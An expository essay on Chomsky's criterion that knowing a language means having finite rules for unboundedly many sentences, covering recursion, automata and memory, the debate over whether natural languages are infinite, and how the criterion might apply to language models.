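# Chomsky's criterion of an infinitely extensible language as a test of human and machine competence

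## What it means to know an infinite language

Noam Chomsky, the American linguist who founded generative grammar in the 1950s, holds that anyone who knows a language has mastered a finite system of rules that determines the form and meaning of infinitely many sentences. This standard is demanding because no speaker ever produces or understands more than a finite number of sentences. Machines are finite too, and now that computer programs write fluent prose, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether the standard applies to these programs and whether they meet it.

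In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky wrote that "knowledge of a language involves the implicit ability to understand indefinitely many sentences." He inferred that a description of such knowledge must contain rules that can apply repeatedly to produce indefinitely many structures. He called such a system a generative grammar if it is fully explicit and leaves nothing to the reader's good sense.

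Chomsky did not present the idea as new. Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian scholar of language, had written in a work published in 1836, the year after his death, that a language must make infinite use of finite means. Humboldt's notion of infinity was looser. Bossong (1979), in *Über die zweifache Unendlichkeit der Sprache* ("On the Twofold Infinity of Language"), points out that Chomsky counts sentences, whereas Humboldt names no such unit and speaks of everything that can be thought. Humboldt also had in mind the making of words, not only their combination. Of the two versions, only Chomsky's can be made exact. He thought nobody had done so earlier because the technical means for stating rules that apply to their own output came out of the foundations of mathematics only from the 1930s on.

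### A grammar with four rules

A very small grammar shows how the trick works.

- S → NP sleeps
- S → NP thinks that S
- NP → Ann
- NP → Bob

S stands for "sentence" and NP for "noun phrase", and the arrow means "rewrite as". Start with S and keep rewriting until only words remain. The first rule followed by the third gives "Ann sleeps". The second rule is the interesting one, since it puts an S back on the page:

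S
NP thinks that S
Bob thinks that S
Bob thinks that NP sleeps
Bob thinks that Ann sleeps

Linguists call a rule recursive when it can apply to its own output, as here, or when it belongs to a chain of rules that leads back to its starting point. The depth of a sentence is the number of times the second rule has applied. There are two sentences at depth 0 ("Ann sleeps", "Bob sleeps") and four at depth 1. A sentence at depth d contains d + 1 names, each of them Ann or Bob, so there are 2^(d+1) sentences at that depth, each 3d + 2 words long. The same four rules produce 2,048 sentences of 32 words at depth 10 and about 2.5 × 10^30 sentences of 302 words at depth 100.

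Each of these sentences is finite, but none is the longest, because putting "Ann thinks that" in front of any of them makes a longer one. A language with this property is unbounded. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) compares it to the whole numbers, each of which is finite although there is no largest. Chomsky considered it a truism that natural languages are unbounded in this sense, but some linguists dispute this.

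In Chomsky's usage, to generate a sentence is to assign it a structure, much as the axioms of arithmetic determine theorems that nobody has written down. He left it to the theory of language use to explain how speakers plan sentences and how hearers work them out, so the four rules do not describe what happens in a speaker's head before they say "Ann".

### What the criterion requires

A speaker meets the criterion by having a finite system of rules that sets no limit on the sentences it covers and gives each one a structure. The speaker need not produce infinitely many sentences, or even unusually long ones. A listener who loses track of who thinks what in a sentence with eight levels of embedding may know the rules perfectly well but have run out of memory. Chomsky allows for this by separating competence (knowledge of the language) from performance (its use).

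Producing new sentences is not enough to meet Chomsky's criterion, though writers on the subject often treat it as if it were. A table with a column of twenty names, a column of twenty verbs and another column of twenty names yields 8,000 sentences such as "Ann admires Bob", most of which will be new to any user of the table. But they all have three words, and the table cannot make longer ones. A speaker whose English worked like the table would say new things every day and still not meet the criterion.

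Speakers also don't need to be able to state the rules of their language. Chomsky thought most of the relevant mental processes lay far beyond awareness, and warned that speakers can be wrong about their own competence. Asking people to recite the grammar of English therefore tests their schooling more than their knowledge of the language, and a chatbot that recites it correctly has not thereby shown that it knows English.

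The demand for structures is the part of the criterion that is easiest to overlook. A grammar weakly generates a set of word strings; it strongly generates a set of structures for them. Portelance and Jasbi (2025), in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, illustrate the difference with the phrase "pancakes or bacon and eggs". It can mean a choice between pancakes and a plate of bacon and eggs, or a choice between pancakes and bacon, with eggs either way. A device that only strings words together can produce the phrase, but it has only one description of it. A grammar with phrases can group the words as "pancakes or (bacon and eggs)" or as "(pancakes or bacon) and eggs", so it accounts for both readings.

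Chomsky considered weak generation to be of "rather marginal linguistic interest", worth attention mainly when a theory fails even at that. If a person or a program accepts the right strings and rejects the wrong ones, that is evidence only about weak generation. To test strong generation, an experimenter has to find out how they group the words, for instance by asking who did what to whom.

### Kinds of embedding, and the memory they need

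The toy grammar always adds new material at the left and leaves the inner sentence at the right, as in "Ann thinks that [Bob thinks that [Ann sleeps]]". Linguists call this right-branching, and the same pattern appears in "this is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese". Left-branching phrases add new material at the right and leave the inner phrase at the left, as in "John's brother's father's uncle".

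Centre-embedding, which Chomsky called nesting, puts a phrase inside another with material on both sides. His example is the clumsy "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up", in which a long noun phrase sits between "called" and "up". When the inner phrase is of the same type as the outer one, the construction is self-embedding. "The rat the cat chased died" is self-embedding of degree one, because a clause about the cat interrupts a clause about the rat. "The rat the cat the dog bit chased died" is of degree two, and most readers will find it hard to follow.

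These patterns differ in the memory they require. The finite automaton, the simplest machine in the theory of computation, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It moves from one state to another according to the next word it reads. Four states are enough for the toy grammar. The automaton starts in the first state and moves to the second when it reads a name. From there, "sleeps" takes it to the final state, while "thinks" takes it to a third state, from which "that" returns it to the start. The same four states can check a sentence a million layers deep, so a language can be infinite without requiring unlimited memory.

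No automaton with a fixed number of states can handle self-embedding of unlimited depth. Sentences of the rat-and-cat kind consist of some number of noun phrases followed by the same number of verbs, a pattern that formal language theorists write AⁿBⁿ. Suppose that an automaton with fifty states could accept all of these sentences and reject any with unequal numbers of noun phrases and verbs. There are more counts from one to fifty-one than there are states, so two different numbers of noun phrases, say twenty and thirty-seven, must leave it in the same state. From then on it cannot treat the two cases differently, so if it accepts twenty verbs after twenty noun phrases, it will also accept twenty verbs after thirty-seven. An automaton with more states will make the same kind of mistake, though it may only appear in longer sentences.

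The automaton lacks a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first retrieved. Fitch and Friederici liken it to the pile of trays in a cafeteria. A machine with a stack stores "rat", "cat" and "dog" in the order it meets them. It then removes "dog" at "bit", "cat" at "chased" and "rat" at "died", which matches each verb with its subject. With an unlimited stack it can do this at any depth. A counter that adds one for each noun phrase and subtracts one for each verb would pick out the same strings but would not record who bit whom, so it would achieve weak generation without strong generation.

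Chomsky concluded that a listener with bounded memory can in principle process left- and right-branching of any length but must eventually fail on repeated nesting. Much of the evidence about the criterion therefore concerns centre-embedding, where a system with unbounded rules and a system with a bounded repertoire ought to perform differently.

### The creative aspect of language use

The criterion is easy to confuse with a broader idea that Chomsky defended at the same time. In *Persistent Topics in Linguistic Theory* (also 1965), he called language use "creative", meaning that ordinary speech is both unbounded and free from the control of outside stimuli. He credited the observation to Descartes, who had added that human speech is appropriate to the situation and to what others have just said.

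Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, stresses that the three properties count as creative only when they occur together. A system can easily have some of them without the others. A program that applied the toy grammar by tossing coins could produce an unlimited number of sentences, and no stimulus around it would control them, but they would fit the conversation only by luck. Recorded announcements at a railway station fit their circumstances very well, but they are finite in number and triggered by the arrival of a train.

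For Descartes, appropriate and unscripted speech was the best available sign that another body had a mind. Chomsky treats such speech as a fact about people. As Carchidi recounts, generative linguists study the system of rules that makes it possible and leave aside how a speaker arrives at a particular remark on a particular occasion, which Chomsky considers a mystery. The criterion of an infinitely extensible language concerns the system of rules. Chomsky called the ability to relate sound and meaning over an infinite range "at least a preliminary condition" on any model of linguistic competence. A machine could have a grammar that meets this condition and still fail Descartes's test.

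### Turning the criterion on machines

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each possible next token. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a large but fixed set of numbers that its developers adjusted during training on huge quantities of text to improve its predictions. At each step it can use only a limited number of preceding tokens, called its context window. A chatbot is a language model with further training and software that manages the turns of the conversation.

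The weights of a language model resemble the finite means in Humboldt's formula. Portelance and Jasbi argue that language models are generative models in the sense of Chomsky's early work, where a grammar was a device that yields all the sentences of a language and no others, and they treat a trained model as something like the grammar of a particular language. Carchidi had argued the year before that such models do not address the creative aspect of language use and so cannot serve as a linguistic theory. The disagreement is partly about what linguistics is for. Whether a given set of weights assigns the right structures at any depth is a narrower question and easier to answer.

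Chomsky offered the criterion as a condition on theories of what a speaker knows, not as a test for speakers to pass. He assumed that people meet it, writing that "obviously" every speaker of a language has mastered and internalized a generative grammar. The criterion can also be applied to machines, since a system of rules need not depend on a particular kind of hardware or brain. But a fair comparison would test both people and machines, rather than assume that people meet the criterion and make only machines demonstrate it.

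Evidence of an unbounded ability is always indirect, because no finite set of trials can establish it. Suppose a subject learns the pattern AⁿBⁿ from examples with two and three items on each side. Fitch and Friederici list ways in which a finite automaton could seem to succeed. It might have memorised the two lengths, or it might accept any run of A's followed by any run of B's. Experimenters can detect memorisation by testing strings with four items on each side, and the looser rule by including foils with unequal numbers of A's and B's. These controls rule out the crude shortcuts, but they cannot rule out a subject whose ability stops one step beyond the longest string in the experiment.

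The case for unbounded rules therefore has to rest on the pattern of a subject's successes and errors, and on which account explains them without undue complexity. Fitch and Friederici repeat one such argument from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt. In his example sentence, fifteen words about a woman's invitation to lecture in New York separate "woman" from "seems to be sick". Any attentive speaker would still notice if the verb were "seem". A learner who relied only on the probabilities of word sequences would need to track sequences at least that long, and by Levelt's lenient calculation would have to estimate more than a billion separate quantities. Children clearly use a better method. This is a good argument against learning from word sequences alone, but it does not support Fitch and Friederici's conclusion that no finite automaton can be adequate. An automaton with one set of states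 for singular subjects and another for plural ones would carry the agreement from "woman" to "seems" across any number of intervening words.

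## Do natural languages have infinitely many sentences?

Chomsky's criterion requires a grammar without limits because he assumed that a language has no longest sentence. Most linguists agree. Geoffrey Pullum, a linguist at Edinburgh, collects examples of this view in *Applying Logic to the Study of Human Language Syntax* (2012), including Howard Lasnik's remark that infinity may be the most fundamental property of human languages. Pullum himself thinks that nobody has ever shown that any human language is infinite. If he is right, the criterion needs a different justification.

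### The standard argument

The usual argument has four steps.

1. "Ann sleeps" is a grammatical sentence of English.
2. Putting "Mary thinks that" in front of any grammatical statement gives another grammatical statement, three words longer.
3. Therefore every grammatical statement has a longer one, and no sentence is the longest.
4. A finite collection of sentences has a longest member, so English has infinitely many sentences.

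Other ways of lengthening an expression, such as adding another "very" to "very nice", work equally well. Step 4 is simple mathematics, so the argument depends mainly on step 2. A set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to a member always yields a member of the set. Step 2 is thus the claim that English is closed under adding "Mary thinks that".

Pullum and the philosopher Barbara Scholz challenged this step in a 2005 paper and again in "Recursion and the Infinitude Claim" (2010). *Just how big are natural languages?* (Langendoen 2010) reports their view that the argument is either unsound or begs the question. Speakers can vouch for step 2 only for sentences short enough to judge. If step 2 covers just those sentences, step 3 does not follow. If it covers sentences of every length, anyone who doubts that English is infinite has the same reason to doubt step 2.

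In his lectures Pullum recasts the argument as a mathematical induction: "very nice" is grammatical, and for every whole number n, if the phrase with n "verys" is grammatical then so is the phrase with n + 1. He objects that "for every whole number n" already assumes an endless supply of phrases. He compares this to arguing that one year is a possible age for a human being, and that adding a year to a possible age gives another possible age, which would imply that people could live to be a thousand. That argument fails because human cells can divide only a limited number of times. Similarly, if every dog's mother was a dog, the line of dogs would go back without end, but people domesticated dogs from wolves only about 15,000 years ago.

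Even in mathematics, a pattern can hold for a long run of cases and then fail. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number. Calculations showed that the number of primes never exceeds this estimate below 10^14, but mathematicians have proved that it exceeds the estimate infinitely often beyond that range.

These parallels show that extrapolation can fail, but they are not quite fair to the linguists. We know about the limit on human age and the origin of dogs from separate evidence, whereas nobody has found a point at which another "very" turns a phrase from tedious into ungrammatical. Pullum replies that linguists need grounds for preferring "the process goes on forever" to "grammaticality tapers off at some vague point", and that they have none that do not assume the answer. Speakers' reactions cannot settle the question, because every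 theory predicts that speakers will reject enormously long sentences. Pullum later points out in *Theorizing About the Syntax of Human Language* that if English does have infinitely many sentences, nearly all of them are unacceptable to everybody, since uttering one would take longer than a person can stay awake. Linguists who believe in an unbounded grammar attribute the rejection to limits on memory and patience, while a sceptic can attribute it to the grammar.

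Lobina (2011), in *"A Running Back" and Forth*, a review of the volume that contains the 2010 paper, replies that the other side should bear the same burden of proof. If a language seems to have no way of placing one clause inside another or joining sentences with "and", it does not follow that its sentences have a maximum length. That is correct, but it shows only that neither side has proved its case. This is compatible with Pullum's position, since he does not claim that English is finite, only that the question has no answer and that grammarians don't need one.

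### Grammars that leave the number open

Pullum blames the habit of asking this question on generative grammar, which Chomsky introduced. For Pullum, a generative grammar is a procedure for building expressions, and it defines the set of everything the procedure could build. That set is either finite, in which case the rules determine the length of its longest sentence, or it has as many members as there are whole numbers. A linguist who writes such a grammar has to choose between a finite and an infinite set, whatever the evidence.

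Pullum and others have developed an alternative called model-theoretic syntax, in which a grammar is a list of statements that are true or false of a given structure. The four rules for Ann and Bob become two conditions on structures. A sentence must consist of a name followed either by "sleeps" or by "thinks that" and a sentence, and a name must be "Ann" or "Bob". "Bob thinks that Ann sleeps" is well formed if both conditions hold at every point in its structure. The conditions are used to check structures, not to build them, and do not specify how many structures there are. Pullum and Scholz call such a grammar cardinality-neutral, cardinality meaning the size of a set.

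Pullum illustrates this with the condition that whenever A links to B and B links to C in a network, A also links to C. Finitely many networks satisfy this condition if the candidates are networks of acquaintance among living people, but infinitely many satisfy the same condition if the candidates are all the finite networks that mathematicians can define.

This neutrality depends on leaving the range of candidates open. Once a linguist admits every finite structure as a candidate, the two conditions on Ann and Bob pick out exactly the infinite set that the four rules generate. Nefdt (2024) emphasises such correspondences in *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics*. In 1960, for instance, the mathematician Richard Büchi proved that the sets of strings definable in a certain logical language are exactly those that finite automata can recognise. Nefdt concludes that the two styles of grammar may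 be alternative models of one linguistic reality, and that Pullum infers too much from the difference between them. Even if infinitude is a by-product of generative grammars, it could still be real, as some by-products of models turn out to be. The physicist Paul Dirac at first dismissed the negative-energy solutions of his equations as features of the mathematics, but they later led him to predict a new particle, the positron.

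The neutral grammar also contains no limit, which is more useful for the criterion. A linguist who believed that English allows at most nine layers of "thinks that" would have to add a third condition. The two conditions are finite and set no limit, as Chomsky required, but they imply nothing about how many sentences exist.

### More sentences than there are whole numbers

Terence Langendoen's position in this dispute is odd. In *The Vastness of Natural Languages* (1984), he and the linguist Paul Postal published the objection to the standard argument some twenty years before Pullum and Scholz, but they went on to claim that natural languages are larger than anyone had supposed.

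Langendoen and Postal based their argument on the word "and". Linguists don't cap the number of sentences "and" can join at nine, or nine million, because the simplest accurate account of conjunction has no such limit. But requiring a conjunction to have finitely many parts is also a cap, and Langendoen and Postal saw no better reason for keeping it. They concluded that if the sentences built with "thinks that" form an infinite list, English also has a sentence joining all the members of any selection from that list, even an infinite selection.

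There are more such selections than whole numbers. Suppose someone claims to have numbered them all. We can then make a new selection that contains the first sentence exactly when selection 1 leaves it out, the second sentence exactly when selection 2 leaves it out, and so on. The new selection differs from every numbered one on at least one sentence, so the numbering was incomplete. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, devised this method of proof in the nineteenth century.

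If Langendoen and Postal are right that natural languages contain infinitely long sentences, Chomsky's criterion cannot be met. A generative grammar derives each sentence in a finite number of steps, so it cannot derive an infinitely long one. Rauff, who reviewed their book for *Computational Linguistics*, lists among its theses that no constructive grammar can be adequate for any natural language.

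*A critique of The Vastness of Natural Languages by Langendoen and Postal* (Hart, 2021) finds faults in the book's mathematics. One of the book's proofs, taken literally, establishes that "Tom and Jerry" is a sentence built from the set {Laurel, Hardy}. Hart also objects, more generally, that a grammar whose rules set no limit on size does not guarantee sentences of every size, which must be assumed separately. This is a good objection to infinite conjunctions, and it counts equally against the standard argument for infinitely many sentences, since the lack of a rule against million-word sentences does not show that English contains any.

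By 2010 Langendoen had given up part of the claim. He now distinguishes the finite set of expressions that speakers' judgements show to be in the language from the infinite set that a generative grammar projects from them. The language lies somewhere between the two. To find out where, he asks what speakers need, following the American linguist Edward Sapir, who wrote in 1924 that every language is equipped to express whatever its speakers may think of. Nobody has shown a pressing need for infinitely long sentences. The best candidate is mutual belief, where Ann believes something, Bob believes that Ann believes it, Ann believes that Bob believes that she does, and so on forever. But speakers can express this by saying "we both know".

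On this approach, a language can express everything its speakers need to say and still be finite. For example, a community might need only k simple statements, combined freely with "not", "and" and "or". Langendoen calculates that such a language has 2^(2^k) sentences, if sentences with the same logical content count as one. With ten simple statements the total is 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. It is finite because combinations eventually repeat what others have already expressed.

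Embedding under "thinks that" is different because each layer adds something new. Ann's opinion of Bob's opinion, for example, is not the same as Bob's opinion. A community that needs to report thoughts about thoughts without limit needs an infinite language, but nobody needs the hundredth layer. Langendoen finds an unlimited need only by setting aside speakers' limits of time and memory, which makes an infinite language inevitable. He concludes that the question remains open and that the answer may vary from one language to another.

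### Which supports which, recursion or infinity?

In 2002, Chomsky and the biologists Marc Hauser and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion is a core property of the human language faculty and that it yields an infinite language. Linguists also argue in the opposite direction, that because a language has infinitely many sentences and a speaker is finite, the speaker's grammar must be recursive. Stout and Tiede (2010), in *Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling*, point out that using both arguments together is circular. In their view, linguists choose infinity when they choose a model, rather than deriving it.

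Each inference is also weaker than it looks. Nefdt describes a small grammar by Pullum and Scholz with the rule VP → VP VP (a verb phrase may consist of two verb phrases). The rule is recursive, but the rest of the grammar lets it apply only once, so the set of sentences stays finite. In Nefdt's account, the linguist Riny Huybregts answers that one should distinguish a procedure's unlimited productivity from the set of sentences it happens to yield. This defends recursion by separating it from any observable infinity of sentences.

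Luuk and Luuk (2012), in *Natural language*, dispute the inference from infinity to recursion. They reserve the word "recursion" for a procedure that starts another copy of itself while it is still running, and they argue that plain repetition, or iteration, can produce the same results. For instance, a program can produce matched strings of the form AⁿBⁿ without calling itself, by starting with an empty string and, n times over, putting an A in front and a B behind. This is a fair warning to anyone who looks for self-calling procedures in the brain. It does not affect the criterion, because every pass through the loop wraps the string that the previous pass produced, and linguists already count that as recursion. The loop also has to store a string that keeps growing, so iteration does not remove the need for unlimited memory.

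Luuk and Luuk go further and maintain that natural language is finite, only too large for anyone to count physically. Their proof is roughly that a language might have any of infinitely many finite limits, each with a probability above zero, or it might have no limit, and that one possibility against infinitely many must have probability zero. This is a mistake, because probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on for the finite limits add up to 1/2, which leaves 1/2 for no limit.

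Their point about imagination is stronger. People find it obvious that one could go on adding clauses forever, but this doesn't show that they have an unbounded rule in their heads. One can also imagine deriving every whole number from 20,098 by adding or subtracting one, and nobody supposes that the brain does arithmetic that way. The idea that there is no longest sentence is a belief about language, and a person could hold it even if the system they speak with had a limit.

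Chomsky may never have needed infinity to justify recursive rules. Mallory (2021), in *Why is Generative Grammar Recursive?*, points out that in 1956 Chomsky described the infinitude of language as an assumption that simplifies the grammar, but by 2000 he called it the most elementary property of the language faculty, something for linguists to explain. Mallory considers this change illegitimate, just as it would be a mistake for physicists to treat a surface as frictionless to simplify a calculation and then try to explain why it has no friction.

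On Mallory's reading, Chomsky's original complaint against traditional grammars was that they relied on the reader's understanding. The Danish linguist Otto Jespersen, for example, wrote a large grammar of English that makes sense only to people who already understand English. An account of what it is to know English cannot rely on such a reader, because it would then have to explain what the reader knows, and so on without end. The theory of recursive functions offered a solution, because a machine can carry out a recursive definition step by step without understanding it. That would be a reason to write grammars as recursive definitions even if English were finite.

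The argument gives the criterion only limited support. It is a reason to want fully explicit rules, but a finite list can also be explicit, since a machine can look things up in it without understanding them. Mallory admits that the argument shows at most that a recursive grammar can represent a speaker's knowledge, and that other representations may do as well. The number of possible sentences does not set language apart either. Mallory notes that there are at least about 10^120 possible forty-move games of chess, far more than anyone could memorise, yet few people conclude that chess players have a special faculty of recursion.

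### The price of a limit

The objection to the list is its length, as Chomsky argued in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), where he warned that a grammar without recursive devices would be "prohibitively complex". Kornai (2014), in *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy*, shows how recursion makes a grammar smaller. Suppose a coin is tossed until it lands tails, and each sentence consists of one "great-" for every head, followed by "grandfather was a true pioneer". There is no longest sentence, although the average length is about six words, and the grammar needs two states. Forbidding sentences with nine or more "greats" removes only about two sentences in a thousand, but the grammar then needs at least ten states to keep count, so the smaller language has the larger grammar. Pullum accepts that results of this kind explain why linguists like recursive rules, but concludes that linguists have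 mistaken an effect of their descriptive tools for a property of language.

Kornai doesn't think that removing the limit on a rule always makes a grammar simpler. A rule that lets an adjective attach to a noun phrase gives "white dog" and "big white dog", and it is simpler without a limit. A similar rule for quantifiers would give "every some dog", which English speakers reject, so the grammar is simpler if that rule applies only once. Linguists therefore have to decide rule by rule whether a limit is needed. One unlimited rule is enough to make a language infinite, so Kornai expects most languages to be infinite and a few, by chance, to have no such rule. Some linguists report languages like this, without embedded clauses.

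Kornai also doubts that the distinction between finite and infinite languages matters as much as the dispute over it suggests. The coin-tossing language has infinitely many messages, but the long ones are so rare that a message carries only two bits of information on average. A report of a fair die roll has just six possible values but carries about 2.6 bits. A finite language can thus be more informative than an infinite one, so the need to communicate gives speakers no general reason to prefer infinite languages.

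### Potential and completed infinity

Part of the disagreement is about the word "infinite". Linnebo and Shapiro's *Actual and Potential Infinity* (2019) notes that from Aristotle until the nineteenth century, most major philosophers and mathematicians rejected completed infinities. They accepted only potential ones, where another member can always be added but all the members are never present at once. Cantor's set theory treats an infinite collection as a finished object with a size, and modern mathematicians mostly follow him.

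"For any sentence there could be a longer one" is a claim about potential infinity, while "the set of English sentences has infinitely many members" is a claim about completed infinity. The standard argument goes from the first kind to the second between steps 3 and 4. Chomsky's criterion requires only potential infinity, because it is met if the rules can always produce another sentence. This distinction also answers Langendoen and Postal's appeal to infinite conjunctions, since a speaker who keeps adding "and" produces longer and longer sentences but never an infinitely long one.

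It does not answer Pullum, however. "One could always make a longer sentence" restates step 2. "Could" has to mean that the rules of the language always permit a longer sentence, not that a person could physically make one, because people die and, as Luuk and Luuk add, the part of the universe that could support any computation is finite too. But the dispute is about whether those rules contain a limit.

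The remaining way to settle that dispute is to ask which account of the rules is the simplest that fits what speakers do. If infinitude is an idealisation, as Chomsky's 1956 remark implies, the criterion becomes a claim about the simplest description of a speaker's knowledge. The best account of how somebody uses "thinks that" sets no limit on the number of layers, and it attributes trouble with long sentences to memory and attention. Lobina defends a version of this view when he writes that the recursion Chomsky cares about belongs to the procedure underlying speech, and that linguists borrow mathematics as a tool, without aiming to prove theorems about languages.

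On this reading, the claim could be false. "Every some dog" is only three words long, so memory limits can't explain why it sounds odd, and a limit in the grammar is the better explanation. If speakers balked as sharply at the third "thinks that", however much time and paper they had, a grammatical limit would be justified there too. But a simple description of a language is not in itself a discovery about the brain. Mallory notes that if infinitude is only an idealisation, the standard argument shows at most that linguists' models must use recursive rules, not that speakers' minds do. Showing that speakers themselves have an unbounded system requires evidence of how they fail and how those failures change when memory limits are relaxed.

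## How finite speakers can know an infinite language

The simplest account of how people use English sets no limit on nesting, but people can keep very little in mind while they listen to a sentence. In the 1950s Chomsky proved that no device with a fixed amount of memory can handle unlimited nesting. This seems to mean that either English has a limit or nobody fully knows it. In 1963 Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller replied that a device can contain a complete system of rules and still lack the memory to apply them in every case.

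### The proof

The argument about the automaton with fifty states concerned equal numbers of nouns and verbs. Chomsky's own proof concerns pairs of words that require each other. Chomsky, in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), used three sentence patterns, in which each S stands for a statement:

- If S, then S.
- Either S, or S.
- The man who said that S is arriving today.

In the patterns "If S, then S", "Either S or S" and "The man who said that S is arriving today", S stands for any sentence. "If" requires "then", "either" requires "or", and "man" requires "is", where "men" would require "are". Since S can itself follow one of these patterns, the pairs can sit inside one another. In "If either the man who said that Ann sleeps is arriving today or Bob is wrong, then we can leave", the linked words come in the order "if", "either", "man", "is", "or", "then", so the last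 three pair with the first three in reverse order.

Chomsky defined this linkage exactly. Two positions in a sentence depend on each other if changing the word in the earlier position makes the sentence ungrammatical and a suitable change in the later position makes it grammatical again. For example, replacing "if" with "either" in "If Ann sleeps, then Bob sleeps" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and also replacing "then" with "or" repairs it. The first condition matters as much as the second, because nesting puts a language beyond a finite automaton only when the language excludes mismatched strings. The language made up of any number of A's followed by any number of B's contains every string AⁿBⁿ, but an automaton needs only two states for it because it allows mismatches too.

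Suppose a sentence opens with m words such as "if" or "either", before any of the words that complete them, such as "then" or "or". With at least two choices for each opening word, there are at least 2^m possible openings, and each needs a different sequence of completing words. If two openings left the automaton in the same state, it would accept the same endings after both, and would therefore accept a mismatch. So it needs at least 2^m states. Ten layers that each begin with "if" or "either" require at least 1,024 states, and every further layer doubles that minimum. If English allows such layers without limit, no finite automaton can generate all the sentences of English and nothing else.

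Rewriting rules can generate some infinite languages that no finite automaton can. *On the Limits of Finite-State Description*, a two-page report by Chomsky from the same year, describes a miniature language in which a string of a's and b's is followed by its mirror image, as in "abba" or "aabbaa". Four rules generate all its strings: Z → aZa, Z → bZb, Z → aa and Z → bb. In *On Certain Formal Properties of Grammars* (1959), Chomsky compared classes of grammar more systematically, from those equivalent to Turing machines, the most general computing devices, down to finite automata. One class consists of grammars that, like the four rules, rewrite one symbol at a time regardless of its neighbours. Chomsky and, independently, a group led by the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel showed that a finite automaton can generate the language of such a grammar if and only if some grammar of the same class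 generates it without centre-embedding.

Chomsky's proof that no finite automaton can generate English depends on nesting having no limit. He granted that if nesting stops at some depth, a finite automaton can generate the language, since even a list of sentences counts as a trivial automaton. He objected that such a grammar would be too complex to be useful. His objection is reasonable, because the number of states doubles with each layer, and a limit of twenty layers would require more than a million. But speakers also have bounded memories, and if that makes them finite automata, the unwieldy grammar with a limit would correctly describe what they know.

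### Tables of word sequences

The crudest finite model of a speaker is a table that gives the probability of each possible next word after every run of k words. In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky (1963) examined it as a model of human speech and asked whether its limitations resemble ours. They did not reject it merely for making mistakes, since people make mistakes too.

Miller and Chomsky's main objection was the same as Levelt's in the example of the woman invited to New York. A table that connects a subject to a verb some fifteen words later has too many entries for a child to learn. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000^15, or 10^45, sequences of fifteen words. To make the task much easier, they supposed that a child learns sequences of word classes instead of words, and that on average only four classes can follow at any point. That still leaves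 4^15, or about 10^9, probabilities. They put the length of childhood at 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, so a child would have to learn ten probabilities every second, and would need to meet each sequence several times to estimate its probability reliably.

This is a strong argument against the table, but it applies only to a learner who estimates each probability separately. A learner who treats similar contexts alike has far fewer quantities to estimate. Language models do this, which lets them use contexts much longer than fifteen words. The count therefore does not show that a learner needs a grammar.

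### Knowing the rules without room to use them

Miller and Chomsky proposed a different finite device, M, which stores the rules of a generative grammar G and has a limited workspace. When M receives a string of words, it tries to assign the structures that G assigns to that string. It never accepts a string that G does not generate, but it may run out of workspace on one that G does generate. An engineer could build another device, M*, designed only for the sentences that M can manage. M and M* would succeed and fail on the same sentences.

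Miller and Chomsky explained the difference by comparing M to a person who knows the rules of arithmetic perfectly but cannot do many calculations in their head. Suppose Ann has learned long multiplication. She can work out 23 × 14 in her head, but not 4,738 × 9,216. Bob has never learned a method but has memorised the answer to every multiplication Ann can do in her head. Without anything to write on, they get the same answers right. With pencil and paper, Ann can work out 4,738 × 9,216, but Bob still cannot.

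M resembles Ann in this respect, and M* resembles Bob. With more memory, M can handle harder sentences "without additional instruction", whereas M* would need to be redesigned. Miller and Chomsky concluded that only devices like M are of psychological interest, because only they can explain why people do better with memory aids. They treated this improvement as common knowledge and cited no experiment.

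Their proposal removes the apparent contradiction. A speaker can know a language with unlimited nesting in the way that Ann knows multiplication, by having rules that cover cases too hard to work out unaided. The proposal also gives the word "know" some content that observers can check, because saying that a speaker knows the rules implies something about what would happen if the speaker had more memory, as well as about the sentences the speaker understands now.

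### What a given amount of workspace buys

Miller and Chomsky formally defined a sentence's degree of self-embedding. Their definition represents the sentence's structure as a tree and counts phrases of the same type along a downward path. After the first, a phrase counts only if it has material on both sides within the last one counted. If the highest count on any path is m + 1, the degree is m.

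Chomsky had already found a mechanical procedure that takes a grammar G and a number m and produces a finite transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads. The transducer outputs a structure that G assigns to the sentence it reads, as long as that structure has degree m or less. No device with bounded memory can do better in general. Raising m covers more sentences, and every sentence of G is covered at some value of m. With an unlimited stack instead of a fixed workspace, a single device can handle all the sentences of G.

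Miller and Chomsky illustrated this with the language a\*cb\*, which consists of any number of a's, one c and any number of b's. A finite automaton with two states can recognise it. Suppose the grammar is S → aS, S → Sb and S → c, where the first rule adds an a on the left and the second adds a b on the right. The string "aacbb" then has six structures, one for each order in which two a's and two b's can be added. The degree is one if both a's are added before both b's or after them, and two for the other four structures. A transducer built for m = 1 cannot assign those four, so it can handle the string but not all the structures the grammar gives it, which illustrates the difference between weak and strong generation.

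The transducer can also choose a wrong path as it reads and find no analysis of a grammatical sentence. If it finds a structure, we know that the sentence is grammatical, but if it fails, we can't tell whether the sentence is grammatical or not. Miller and Chomsky regarded this as a defect in their model and left open how to repair it, but human listeners, too, are often baffled at first by sentences that they later understand.

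The claim that M needs no redesign is less straightforward than the comparison with arithmetic suggests. As tables of states, the transducers for m = 2 and m = 3 are different machines, and the table for m = 2 could equally well describe M\*. M counts as the same device with more memory only if we describe it as a stored grammar attached to an adjustable workspace. An engineer can check whether a machine is built that way, but psychologists can't inspect a speaker like this, so they have to rely on what speakers do when they have more memory.

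### Grammatical but unacceptable

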